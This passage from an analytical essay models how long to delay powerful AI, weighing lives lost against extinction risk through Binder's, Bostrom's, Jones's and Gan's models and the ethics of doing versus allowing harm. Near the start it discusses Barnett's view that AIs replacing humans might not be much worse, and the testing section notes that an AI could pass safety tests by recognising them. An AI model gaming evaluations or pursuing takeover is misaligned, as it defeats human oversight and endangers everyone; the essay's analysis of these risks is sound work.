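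Nobody has shown that a great future requires powerful AI, and setting $v$ at a billionth seems far too confident. If there is even a 1% chance that people could reach such a future slowly without it, $v$ is about 0.01, ten million times higher. But this does little to justify never building it, since building would still be better at any risk below 99%. The option of building later, once it is safer, makes it unnecessary to accept such a gamble.

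### What if AIs replaced humans?

These calculations assign no value to the future after an AI catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, objected to this in 2025. A giant asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that killed or disempowered humans could spread through the galaxies and build a flourishing civilisation of their own. Utilitarians are supposed to care about well-being or satisfied preferences regardless of species, so Barnett argues that the astronomical waste argument gives no clear reason to delay AI. He thinks the usual case for delay rests instead on a preference for the human species as such.

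Barnett thinks human extinction would be a terrible outcome for everyone alive at the time. But he doesn't think replacement by AIs would necessarily be far worse than replacement by another generation of humans, which will happen to everyone alive today if nobody cures ageing. He also accepted that someone could make a consistent utilitarian case for delay, for example by showing that AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering, but he complained that advocates of delay rarely make that case.

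If lost galaxies are the only harm from delay, Barnett's objection succeeds only when AI successors are very nearly as valuable as human ones. Let $a$ be the value of the AI civilisation as a share of the human one. Preventing a takeover then saves only $1-a$ of the future's value. If $a$ is 0.99, a one-point cut in the risk of takeover still justifies up to half a million years of delay. The objection is much stronger once we count other dangers. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would leave no AI civilisation behind, so the whole future would be lost. On the superforecasters' hazard, a one-point cut justifies up to 125 years of delay if AI successors are worth nothing, but only about 12 years if they are worth 90% as much as humans. On Ord's figures, the same cut justifies little more than one year in the 90% case.

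A common reply is that AIs might not feel anything, in which case their civilisation could contain vast machinery and no well-being. High intelligence may not guarantee consciousness. A machine that took random actions and rewound time whenever the result contained too few paperclips would steer the world very effectively towards paperclips without thinking or feeling anything. Such a machine is impossible, but it illustrates how something could achieve complicated goals without a mind.

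Barnett answers that many mainstream theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and AIs could process it in the same way as brains. Consciousness also seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a simple worm more than 530 million years ago, so it may not be especially rare. The octopus is only suggestive evidence about AI, because it is an animal with neurons that had to survive in the same physical world as our ancestors, while developers make AI very differently. Barnett's better point is that unconscious AI would be a reason for delay only if delay made conscious successors more likely. Even people who succeeded in aligning AI might fill the galaxies with unconscious machines if those were cheaper.

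**Values.** Other critics say AIs would probably care about the wrong things. Humans share genes and culture with their descendants, so they can expect to agree with them about a lot, but they can't assume the same about an AI. Barnett asks whose values set the standard, since humans disagree with each other. He expects AIs that learn from human writing to pick up many human concepts of what matters. He also doubts that humans would use the universe as a utilitarian would want. Few people want to create as many happy beings as possible, and many would rather leave nature alone.

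A human future could go well on utilitarian terms even if not everyone is a utilitarian. Satisfying what most people want for themselves and their families would take a tiny part of the galaxies' resources, and a minority who cared about creating good lives could use much of the rest. The AIs that replace humans in a catastrophe, meanwhile, would be ones willing to take over by force, which is some evidence against their caring about the well-being of others.

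One critic said that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be valuable. Barnett replied that nobody had evidence that it would not be. He thought AIs might turn out better or worse than humans, so he recommended suspending judgment and saw no more reason to treat delay as the default than acceleration.

Suspending judgment about whether an AI civilisation would be worth more than a human one is hard, because the expected value depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose someone thinks an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth ten times as much as a human one or a tenth as much. On average it is worth about five human civilisations, which favours replacement. But if they measure value in AI civilisations instead, the same beliefs imply that a human civilisation is worth about five AI civilisations on average, which favours keeping the human one. This sort of ignorance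 therefore can't justify either delay or acceleration.

Critics told Barnett that if nobody knows what AIs will value, people should find out before AIs replace them. Barnett replied that delay is also dangerous, because it makes AIs more likely to serve human interests and so might entrench human values that are worse than the AIs' own. This is possible, but humans who stayed in control could still study AIs and hand over to them later, whereas they couldn't reverse a handover after losing control. So delay still has option value, as long as people can learn something about AI minds and are willing to act on what they learn.

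**What people want.** People can also answer Barnett's charge of favouring one species by saying that they do favour it. Many who hope for a long future would welcome one full of digital copies of human minds, so they aren't attached to human genes. Barnett thinks this is still favouritism, because they value the copies only for being copies of humans. Another critic replied that existing people strongly prefer humanity to continue, while AIs that don't exist yet have no preferences to frustrate. That gives even a utilitarian who counts preferences a reason to side with humans, though the preferences of AIs would count too once they exist.

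Barnett doubts that the preference for humanity is very strong, since people spend most of their money on themselves and their children. But one person's savings can hardly affect whether humanity survives, so spending habits reveal little about how much people care. He also imagined a choice between two futures. In the first, a hundred years of utopia end in painless extinction, and friendly or at least sentient aliens inherit the world. In the second, people live through two hellish years, die painfully and are replaced by new humans. He suspected that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the two futures also differ in how long people live and how much they suffer, so the choice shows only that people care about other things besides the survival of the species.

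The table shows the loss from each delay under four views. It excludes any safety gained by waiting and any cures that ordinary medicine might find.

| What matters | Ten-year delay | A century's delay | Never building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Up to about 620 million of them die for lack of cures | Nearly all of them die before the cures arrive | All of them die without the cures, so little changes from a century's delay |
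| All future lives, if AI successors would be worthless | A tiny share of the galaxies, and a chance below 1% that something else ends humanity first | Still a tiny share of the galaxies, but a chance of roughly 1% to 7% that something else ends humanity first | Nearly everything if a great future needs powerful AI, and much less if people could get there slowly |
| All future lives, if AI successors would be as good as humans | The same losses, with almost nothing gained by preventing a takeover | The same larger losses, again with almost nothing gained by preventing a takeover | A great future under either humans or AIs, unless people could get there slowly |
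| The survival of humanity for its own sake | A small chance that something else ends humanity first | A larger chance of the same thing | Nothing while humanity survives, and everything if another danger ends it that powerful AI would have prevented |

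## How long a delay is worth its cost?

Each of those losses may be worth bearing if people use the time to make powerful AI safer, but the gain from waiting shrinks over time. While the step risk is high, a year of research might remove a lot of it. Later, less risk remains to be removed, but people keep dying at about the same rate, so eventually another year of waiting does more harm than good. Researchers have built several models to estimate when that happens, and the answers can differ by decades.

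### Waiting for the sake of humanity's survival

Binder's model from 2021 considers only whether humanity survives. People face a constant background hazard of extinction, $h$, until they launch powerful AI. A successful launch ends all danger, and a failed one kills everyone. Suppose the step risk is $p_0$ today and safety research lowers it at a steady rate $r$, so that it is $p_0e^{-rt}$ after $t$ years. The chance that humanity survives the wait and then launches safely is

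$$e^{-ht}\,(1-p_0e^{-rt}).$$

Write $p$ for the step risk at some moment during the wait. Over the next year, research takes about $rp$ off it. Humanity also has a chance $h$ of dying out from something else that year, but this matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is $h(1-p)$. Waiting pays as long as $rp$ is larger. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

$$rp = h(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p=\frac{h}{h+r}.$$

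The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula. It affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept at the end.

Suppose the step risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, which makes $r$ about 0.105, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is then when the step risk has fallen to about 0.9%, which takes 38 years. Waiting until then would give humanity a 95% overall chance of success, compared with 50% if it launched today. Launching after 25 years or after 60 would still give a 94% chance, so the exact date hardly matters.

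The background hazard affects the length of the wait less than one might expect. The wait is 62 years with the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 12,500 a year, and 40 years with Ord's estimate, which is nearly ten times as high.

The rule also shows why some people would want to launch much sooner than humanity should. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war has ten times as much to fear from waiting as humanity does. By the same formula, it would launch when the step risk fell to about 9%, after 17 years. Better safety methods could lead it to launch even earlier, because the risk would fall sooner to a level that the government accepts but that is still far too high for humanity.

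### Waiting for the sake of people alive today

Bostrom asks instead how long people now alive can expect to live. Their yearly chance of dying is $m_0$ before the launch and $m_1$ after a successful one, as in the launch-or-never test. If the launch comes after $t$ years, the average person can expect

$$\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} \;+\; e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-p_0e^{-rt}\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

more years. The first term is the life people get during the wait. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that follow.

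A further year of waiting again lowers the step risk by $rp$, which is worth $rp/m_1$ years of life. It also gives people one more ordinary year. In return, they run a risk $m_0$ of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, which loses $m_0(1-p)/m_1$ years. Setting the gains equal to the loss gives

$$p=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If people never died after a successful launch, $m_1$ would be zero and this formula would be the same as Binder's, except that it would use one person's chance of dying instead of humanity's chance of dying out. Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 1 in 40 and $m_1$ at 1 in 1,400, so $m_1$ makes little difference. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch after about 9 years under this formula, when the risk is 19%.

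The table applies both models to several launch dates.

| Launch after | Step risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives and launches safely | Average years left for people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 9 years | 19% | 80% | 909 |
| 20 years | 6% | 92% | 813 |
| 38 years | 0.9% | 95% | 561 |
| 100 years | 0.001% | 90% | 152 |

People alive now would do worse with a nearly safe launch of powerful AI in 38 years than with a launch today that has a 50% chance of success, because 61% of them would die during the wait. But launching after 9 years instead of 38 would lower humanity's chance of success by 15 percentage points.

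The two models use the same assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how fast it becomes safer, but they give very different dates because they count different deaths. When an old woman dies and a child is born, Binder's model records no loss, since humanity is as far from extinction as before. Bostrom's model counts her death but not the child's birth. The dates also differ when the starting risk is lower. At 10%, launching at once is best for people alive now, but waiting 22 years is best for humanity.

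The 9-year figure is probably too low even on Bostrom's view, because it is based on a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which is over three times the present death rate. At the actual rate of about 1 in 130, the wait is about 20 years and the launch risk is 6%. The share dying each year would rise as the present population aged, so the right answer is somewhat below 20 years, but still well above 9.

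Like the launch-or-never test, the formula treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse should favor a longer delay.

### Very fast and very slow progress

The more slowly AI becomes safer, the longer people should wait, but only up to a point. The table again starts from a 50% step risk and shows the best wait for different speeds of safety progress.

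| Yearly cut in step risk | Best wait for people alive now | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 3% | 4 years | 90 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 21 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3 years |

Waiting benefits people alive now only if safety research cuts the risk by more than about 2.3% a year. At a lower rate, such as 1%, a year's research takes less than 1.2 percentage points off the 50% risk, which doesn't make up for the people who die in the meantime. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, nearly all the benefit of waiting comes within the first two years.

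The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. If the risk starts at 90% and falls by 2% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 26 years, after which a launch is still more likely than not to kill everyone.

Slow progress can also favour an early launch for humanity, but only if it is extraordinarily slow. With a 50% starting risk and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, that starting risk would have to fall by less than 0.1% a year. The argument that we may as well go ahead because alignment research is getting nowhere therefore depends on the person-affecting view, or on a much higher background hazard than most forecasters give. Even on the person-affecting view, it also depends on research never speeding up. Someone who expected a breakthrough in ten years could have good reason to wait for it.

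### How people value the later years

The formula above doesn't discount later years. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year, centuries of extra life count for less, so the wait in the example rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 and the launch risk falls from 19% to 15%.

A better life after the launch, by contrast, shortens the wait. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the wait would be 6.7 years with the same discounting and 9.2 years without it. Discounting shortens the wait here rather than lengthening it, because impatient people don't like to postpone the better years.

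But there is a limit to how much a better future can shorten the wait. With 3% discounting, even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people in this example should wait more than three and a half years and launch at a risk of 34%. When life after the launch would be that good, people should mainly care about their chance of reaching it, and a short wait improves that chance.

Bostrom allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, which lengthens the best wait again. If life after the launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to about 8.4, with a launch risk of 21%. All these changes leave the best wait between about 3 and 12 years, so they matter less than whether we count future generations.

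### Waiting once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with their work. In his multiphase model, progress is moderate before then, very rapid for the next few weeks or months, fairly rapid for perhaps a year, about moderate again for several years, and very slow after that.

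Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finished system carries a 50% risk. Research cuts the risk at a rate of 90% a year for the first three months, 50% a year for the next twelve months, and 10% a year after that. The risk is 28% after three months and 14% after fifteen. While research is cutting the risk by 50% a year, people alive now should keep waiting until it reaches about 3%. Once progress slows to 10% a year, they should launch at any risk below 19%, and the risk is already 14%. The best pause therefore lasts fifteen months, and the risk at launch is lower than it would be after nine years of steady progress at 10% a year.

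This is why Bostrom recommends hurrying until a system is ready and then pausing before launch. When both the speed of development and the length of the pause can be chosen in his model, the best launch date is often earlier than the date the system would normally be ready. In one case, the system would normally be ready in five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from now.

That advice assumes a burst of rapid progress once the system exists. The assumption is reasonable, because researchers could learn things from a real system that they can't learn from its predecessors. But they might find mostly new problems, or be unable to study it safely. If progress were no faster once the system existed, there would be no special reason to hurry to build it.

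Bostrom then distinguishes making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. In his testing model, people don't know at first whether a new system's risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and think each equally likely. They test the system every time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails its test 30% of the time. By the first test, their average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

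With such tests, people can choose a policy instead of a fixed launch date. For example, they could launch after a certain number of passes, which means waiting longer for systems that turn out to be dangerous. This usually leads to a launch within a year or two, unless the system started out very risky. The tests are crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if developers would really hold back a system that failed. A more basic worry is that an AI might behave well because it recognised the test. A dangerous system could then pass every time, making people more and more confident that it was safe.

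### Growth and extinction

Besides longer life, people stand to gain from faster economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for that growth.

Suppose that each year that people run an advanced AI, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, so the 10% growth outweighs it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is about 12%, which is more than the growth, and people should shut the AI down at once.

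If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, people should keep it running until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. When that happens depends on how much extra consumption improves their well-being. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich if they survived but carries a one in three risk of extinction. If well-being instead levels off towards a maximum, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having run a 4% risk of extinction. Jones considers the second assumption more realistic, and says that the 1% and 2% risks are made up.

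In a second version, people choose either to use AI permanently and face a one-off risk of extinction, or never to use it. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting when well-being levels off as people get richer.

| What AI provides | Deaths continue at the same rate | Death rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 4.9% | 29% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 30% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a 7% risk of extinction, because a rich person can't get much happier by becoming richer. Halving the death rate, so that people live for 200 years rather than 100, justifies a far higher risk. Jones writes that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction, since both affect who is alive. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on medical progress rather than economic growth.

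Jones also finds that if people put enough weight on the distant future, halving the death rate can justify a risk of about 90%. This result seems opposite to the astronomical waste argument because he compares using AI now with never using it. He also assumes that births continue at the same rate, so longer lives mean more people in every later generation. Someone who cared about the distant future and could delay AI to make it safer would usually choose to delay.

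*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) added that option, along with 2% annual growth without AI. This growth makes running AI less attractive, and in one case it cuts the best length of time to run it from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that lowered AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% usually did slightly more harm than good, because it postponed the growth from AI. Houlden first found that choosing a longer pause seldom helped either. But in August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had produced answers that weren't the best ones. With the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile in some further settings.

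### Pacing development month by month

These models mostly treat the launch of powerful AI as a single event. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) covers the months before it. In the paper, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, research to make its models more capable, and safety research. There is a state risk while a dangerous model is in use, and a step risk with each advance to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both.

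Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The period runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed it lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months.

A regulator wants to keep the danger in any month below a ceiling, about 1.6% for each of three companies, without delaying any advance by more than 12 months, in case a rival catches up. Gan studies a plan in which a company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then develops its models at the original pace. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. Model development that would have taken half of its computing power at the start now takes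 an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

If safety research is 69% as productive as in Gan's main scenario, this plan barely keeps both promises and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing for the first two and a half years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, a plan with seven and a half months of preparation also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose only 4.1%.

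For someone who accepts the 75% figure, either plan is an easy choice. But other forecasters give much lower figures, and Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 5%, the more expensive plan would reduce it to about 0.3%, but customers would lose as much as they would if the risk were 75%. The loss also depends on how long development takes. If development took 36 months at full speed, customers would lose 43% of their five-year value.

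Gan calculates that the plan works only if safety research is productive enough. By the end, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. In the main scenario, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety could halve it every 2.9 months, so it would need about 17 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If research were less than 57% as productive as in this scenario, even 30 months would be too short, and no plan could keep both promises.

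Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger from AI. Gan estimated a rate from the AI Futures Project's judgment that outside risk assessments and a cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He treated this policy as if it were a 12-month pause. To have that effect, safety research would need to remove 8.3% of the remaining danger each month, or 64% a year. He uses this rate in his main scenario.

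The rate at which research reduces risk also matters in the simpler models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 64% a year, the best delay is about 3 years for people alive now and about 6 for humanity as a whole. The gap between the two views shrinks from 29 years to about 3. A pause of a few years is therefore a reasonable compromise if research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgment implies, but if research removes only 10% of the risk a year, no single date comes close to satisfying both views.

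If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. In Gan's example, a company limits the share of its computing power used to improve its models. This raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research achieves nothing.

Gan and Bostrom also differ on when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best because what researchers learn protects every later model. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting is clearly better only if research on stronger models is more productive and half of the earlier knowledge goes out of date. Even then, the best pause, which begins after nine months, leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one. But Gan's scenarios start with an AI that can already automate software engineering, so they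 aren't evidence for pausing years before such systems exist.

This model accounts for rivals only through the 12-month deadline. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% in a race and 6.7% with a 24-month pause that both sides respect.

### What is known and what is guessed

Some of the numbers in these models come from good data. Statisticians know how many people die each year and how rarely healthy young adults do. Economists have estimated the value of a year of life and people's willingness to gamble with their lifespans, though they studied much smaller gambles than building powerful AI. The computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, but it may not continue to.

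The most important inputs are guesses, including the starting risk, how fast research lowers it, and whether powerful AI would cure ageing. The background hazard of extinction is also a guess, but a tenfold error in it shifts Binder's date by only about 20 years. The speed of safety research matters much more. Humanity should wait 90 years if research cuts the risk by 3% a year, but only 8 years if it cuts the risk by 50% a year.

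More data may not settle this soon. Researchers can measure how often a model lies or breaks a rule, and whether a new training method reduces that. To estimate the chance of extinction from those measurements, they must also judge how systems that are much stronger will behave, and what those systems could do if they behaved badly. A regulator could still learn something useful without an exact figure. In Gan's model, ruling out the lowest values is enough, and it also makes a safe plan cheaper for customers.

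### When the best answer is never

In Binder's model, giving up powerful AI permanently is never the best choice. A constant background hazard eventually kills everyone, so even a launch with a 99% chance of failure is better than none. But people might reduce that hazard over time, and if they did so fast enough, they would have a good chance of surviving indefinitely without powerful AI. That outcome is still a failure in the model, where only a successful launch counts as success. Someone who thought such a future worth having could reasonably prefer it to a very dangerous launch.

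In Bostrom's model, people should never launch if the step risk is extremely high and research can't lower it. Without discounting, the risk would have to stay above 97%, the limit from the launch-or-never test. At a 3% discount rate, it would only have to stay above 44%. If research kept lowering the risk at a steady rate, however slowly, the risk would eventually fall below any such limit, and launching would become worthwhile for those still alive.

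Jones's limits are much lower if AI brings growth but no medical progress. When well-being levels off as people get richer, he would give up AI that provided 10% growth if the risk were above 4.9% and nobody could reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject a launch under all of these models as long as they thought failure almost certain. If the risk were 10% and research could not reduce it, launching would be worthwhile under Bostrom's model but not under Jones's, unless the AI also helped people live longer.

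## Is causing a disaster worse than failing to prevent one?

These models give every death the same weight. In Bostrom's formula, a woman killed by a rogue AI counts the same as a woman who dies of cancer because nobody built an AI that could cure her. Many people would say the two deaths differ, because the developer who launched the AI killed the first woman, while the people who held back only failed to save the second. If this is right, not building powerful AI could be the better course even when building it would give people more years of life on average.

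### Killing and letting die

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes his two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that when a killing is worse than a letting die, some other difference between the cases makes it worse.

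Warren Quinn replied that the distinction affects how good a reason someone needs, and that Smith and Jones both lack any good reason. He compared the distinction to one involving the right to keep people out of one's home. The police need less reason than ordinary citizens do to override that right, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. Quinn's reply matters for AI because few developers want to kill anyone, and the dispute is over whether their reasons are good enough.

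Frances Kamm offers a case in which the distinction between killing and letting die seems to matter by itself. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others. Clearly the bystander must not turn it, but if killing were no worse than letting die, turning it would be as acceptable as doing nothing.

According to Philippa Foot, people do harm if they start or sustain the sequence of events that leads to it, and allow harm if they fail to stop that sequence. She held that doing harm is usually harder to justify because the right not to suffer interference is stronger than the right to receive help. Fiona Woollard adds that people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only if others may not intrude on them and the owners may sometimes refuse to use them for others' benefit. Morality therefore has to forbid many acts that do harm, while often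 permitting people to let harm happen.

Critics such as Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett doubt that any definition of the difference between doing and allowing harm can both fit people's judgments and pick out something that matters. Bennett's definition is roughly that people do harm when most of the other things they could have done would have avoided it. Pouring salt on a slug is doing harm, while leaving it in the path of a car is allowing harm. But it is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter morally. Bennett suggests that killing seems worse than letting die only because it is usually easier to avoid. Woollard tries to give a better account, but a review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that it misses some clear cases of doing harm. Philosophers haven't settled the question, but a distinction can matter even if no one has defined it perfectly.

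Even people who accept the distinction often think that large enough benefits can justify doing harm. Suppose that each year of life a developer destroys counts as much as $w$ years that a launch adds. The average person has 40 years to lose. If a successful launch adds $g$ years, it is worthwhile when the risk $x$ of killing everyone satisfies

$$(1-x)\,g > 40\,w\,x, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x < \frac{g}{g+40w}.$$

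| Weight on years destroyed | Highest acceptable risk if people then live 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if they gain 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 5% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |

A weight of 1 gives the same limits as the launch-or-never test. A weight of 10 makes little difference if superintelligence would cure ageing, but it rules out most gambles if the gain is only 20 years.

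Quinn would object to deciding the matter by adding up gains and losses. He argued that if others may injure a man whenever they gain more than he loses, the man's body belongs to the community rather than to him. It is his only if his refusal can prevail even when other people's needs are greater.

### The developer and the regulator

On Foot's account, a developer who launches an AI that kills everyone does harm, because the developer starts the harmful sequence. This holds even if the developer meant well or the disaster was far from certain. Someone who kills a victim by poisoning their meals has done the killing even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing.

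The fact that a rival would have built the same AI also doesn't turn killing into letting die. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done it instead, in the same way and at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and Hans's readiness doesn't make this any less wrong. Rivals may still affect how much good a developer's restraint would do.

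Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that distinguishing between doing and allowing harm leads to paralysis. Almost anything people do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so they should apparently do as little as possible. Those acts may cause just as many benefits, but Mogensen and MacAskill think doing good lacks the special importance of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Charlotte Unruh's answer depends on whether an act raises anyone's risk of harm, judged beforehand. As far as anyone can tell, a trip to the shops doesn't. Launching an AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone clearly raises a healthy child's risk, though it might improve a dying patient's chances if cures arrived quickly enough. People can therefore reject paralysis and still object to the launch.

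It is less clear whether a regulator who blocks a cure also does harm, and readers of Bostrom's paper argued about this. One compared a pause imposed by law to holding a gun to a surgeon's head, which surely harms the patient. Another replied that people with cancer can sue a factory that exposed them to a carcinogen, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have discovered the cure. A company that chooses to stop building AI is like the scientist, while a government that forces it to stop is more like the person with the gun.

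Philosophers discuss similar cases in which someone removes another person's protection. A man jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net beneath him, and an enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to have killed him. Yet a doctor who takes a patient off a respirator to save five others seems only to let the patient die. Jeff McMahan argues that removing protection counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs continuing effort or hasn't yet begun to work. A government didn't provide the research it bans, so if McMahan's account also covers cures that don't exist yet, the ban does harm rather than merely allowing it. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a category of its own, but he too thinks it is worse than merely allowing harm when the resources belong to someone else.

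If banning AI does harm, and permitting a launch only allows a company to do harm, then the distinction between doing and allowing harm seems to favour permitting the launch. This is a problem for people who use the distinction to defend a ban.

But a rescue can itself endanger other people. Kamm imagines someone driving five people to hospital for anti-venom they need to survive. One person is blocking the road, and the driver can arrive in time only by running that person over. Kamm thinks the driver must not do it. A police officer who stopped the car would also prevent a rescue, but would be nothing like the enemy with the net, because the driver had no right to save the five that way. A government resembles the enemy if it bans a safe cancer drug, and it resembles the officer if it bans an AI that might cure cancer but has a serious chance of killing everyone. So we can't use the distinction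 to decide whether to ban powerful AI without estimating how dangerous it is.

### Who may take the risk?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, including the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back, because nobody could reliably estimate the risk, eight billion lives were at stake instead of the four in the car, and the driver, unlike Altman, had asked permission.

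OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without a catastrophe, but this doesn't show that the release was reasonable, just as a driver who makes it across hasn't shown that jumping was reasonable. The comparison does, however, understate the possible benefits of AI. Häggström admits that saving five minutes is insignificant compared with the good GPT-5 might do, and the difference would be even greater for an AI that could cure ageing. If one passenger were dying and the hospital was across the canal, a 1% risk might well be worth taking, though the driver ought still to ask the other passengers.

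The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest risk of extinction they would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't give his, but he thinks the present risk is far above it. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

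Getting everyone's permission is impractical, because if each person on Earth had a veto, somebody would use it and no large project could go ahead. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that anything less isn't really informed consent, because some people can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

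A majority vote is a reasonable way to make a collective decision, but it doesn't satisfy the principle behind the taxi case. If two passengers vote to jump and the third votes against, the third hasn't consented. A majority can make a decision legitimate, but on Quinn's view it can't waive another person's right not to be killed. Accepting a majority vote means accepting that some people may have to bear a risk they refused.

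Polls suggest that a launch would not win such a vote now, at least in Britain and the United States. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, published in early 2025, 60% of British respondents favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. In a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for tighter rules, 64% thought people should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Both sponsors had an interest in the results, and people might answer differently if pollsters described the possible cures as vividly as the dangers. The 64% also includes both people who would wait and people who would never build it, so it doesn't show a majority for giving it up permanently.

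Whether people launch a superintelligence or ban it, some of them will face a danger they would have refused. A launch would put everyone at risk, because nobody can launch a superintelligence only for those who want it. Under a ban, some people would die waiting, and they haven't consented either. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 10% risk from a launch, but a ban takes that choice away.

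Requiring consent for every policy that affects who lives and who dies would rule out both launching and waiting. The requirement favours waiting only if consent is needed to impose a new danger but not to leave people exposed to an old one, which is again the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In practice, waiting also lets people hold another vote in five years, which they can't do once they have lost control of an AI.

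William Saunders, who spent three years working on alignment at OpenAI, proposes rules for people inside AI companies in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He writes that he fears the harm from action more than the harm from inaction, because some failures are "unrecoverable". He thinks decision-makers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can and include people with no money or power at stake. They should also have overwhelming evidence that the benefits exceed the risks. He writes that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be.

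On its own, requiring a tenfold margin is less cautious than it sounds. If we measure costs and benefits in years of life, it equals a weight of 10 in the table above, which would permit a 77% risk of extinction in exchange for 1,400-year lives. Saunders would surely reject that, since he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test. His caution comes mostly from requiring that the case for the benefits be as rigorous as the case for the risks, allow for errors in the calculation and pass independent review. Nobody has made a case of that quality for 1,400-year lives. But a permanent ban would also be hard to justify by this standard, since it too imposes a serious loss based on uncertain forecasts.

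### The precautionary principle

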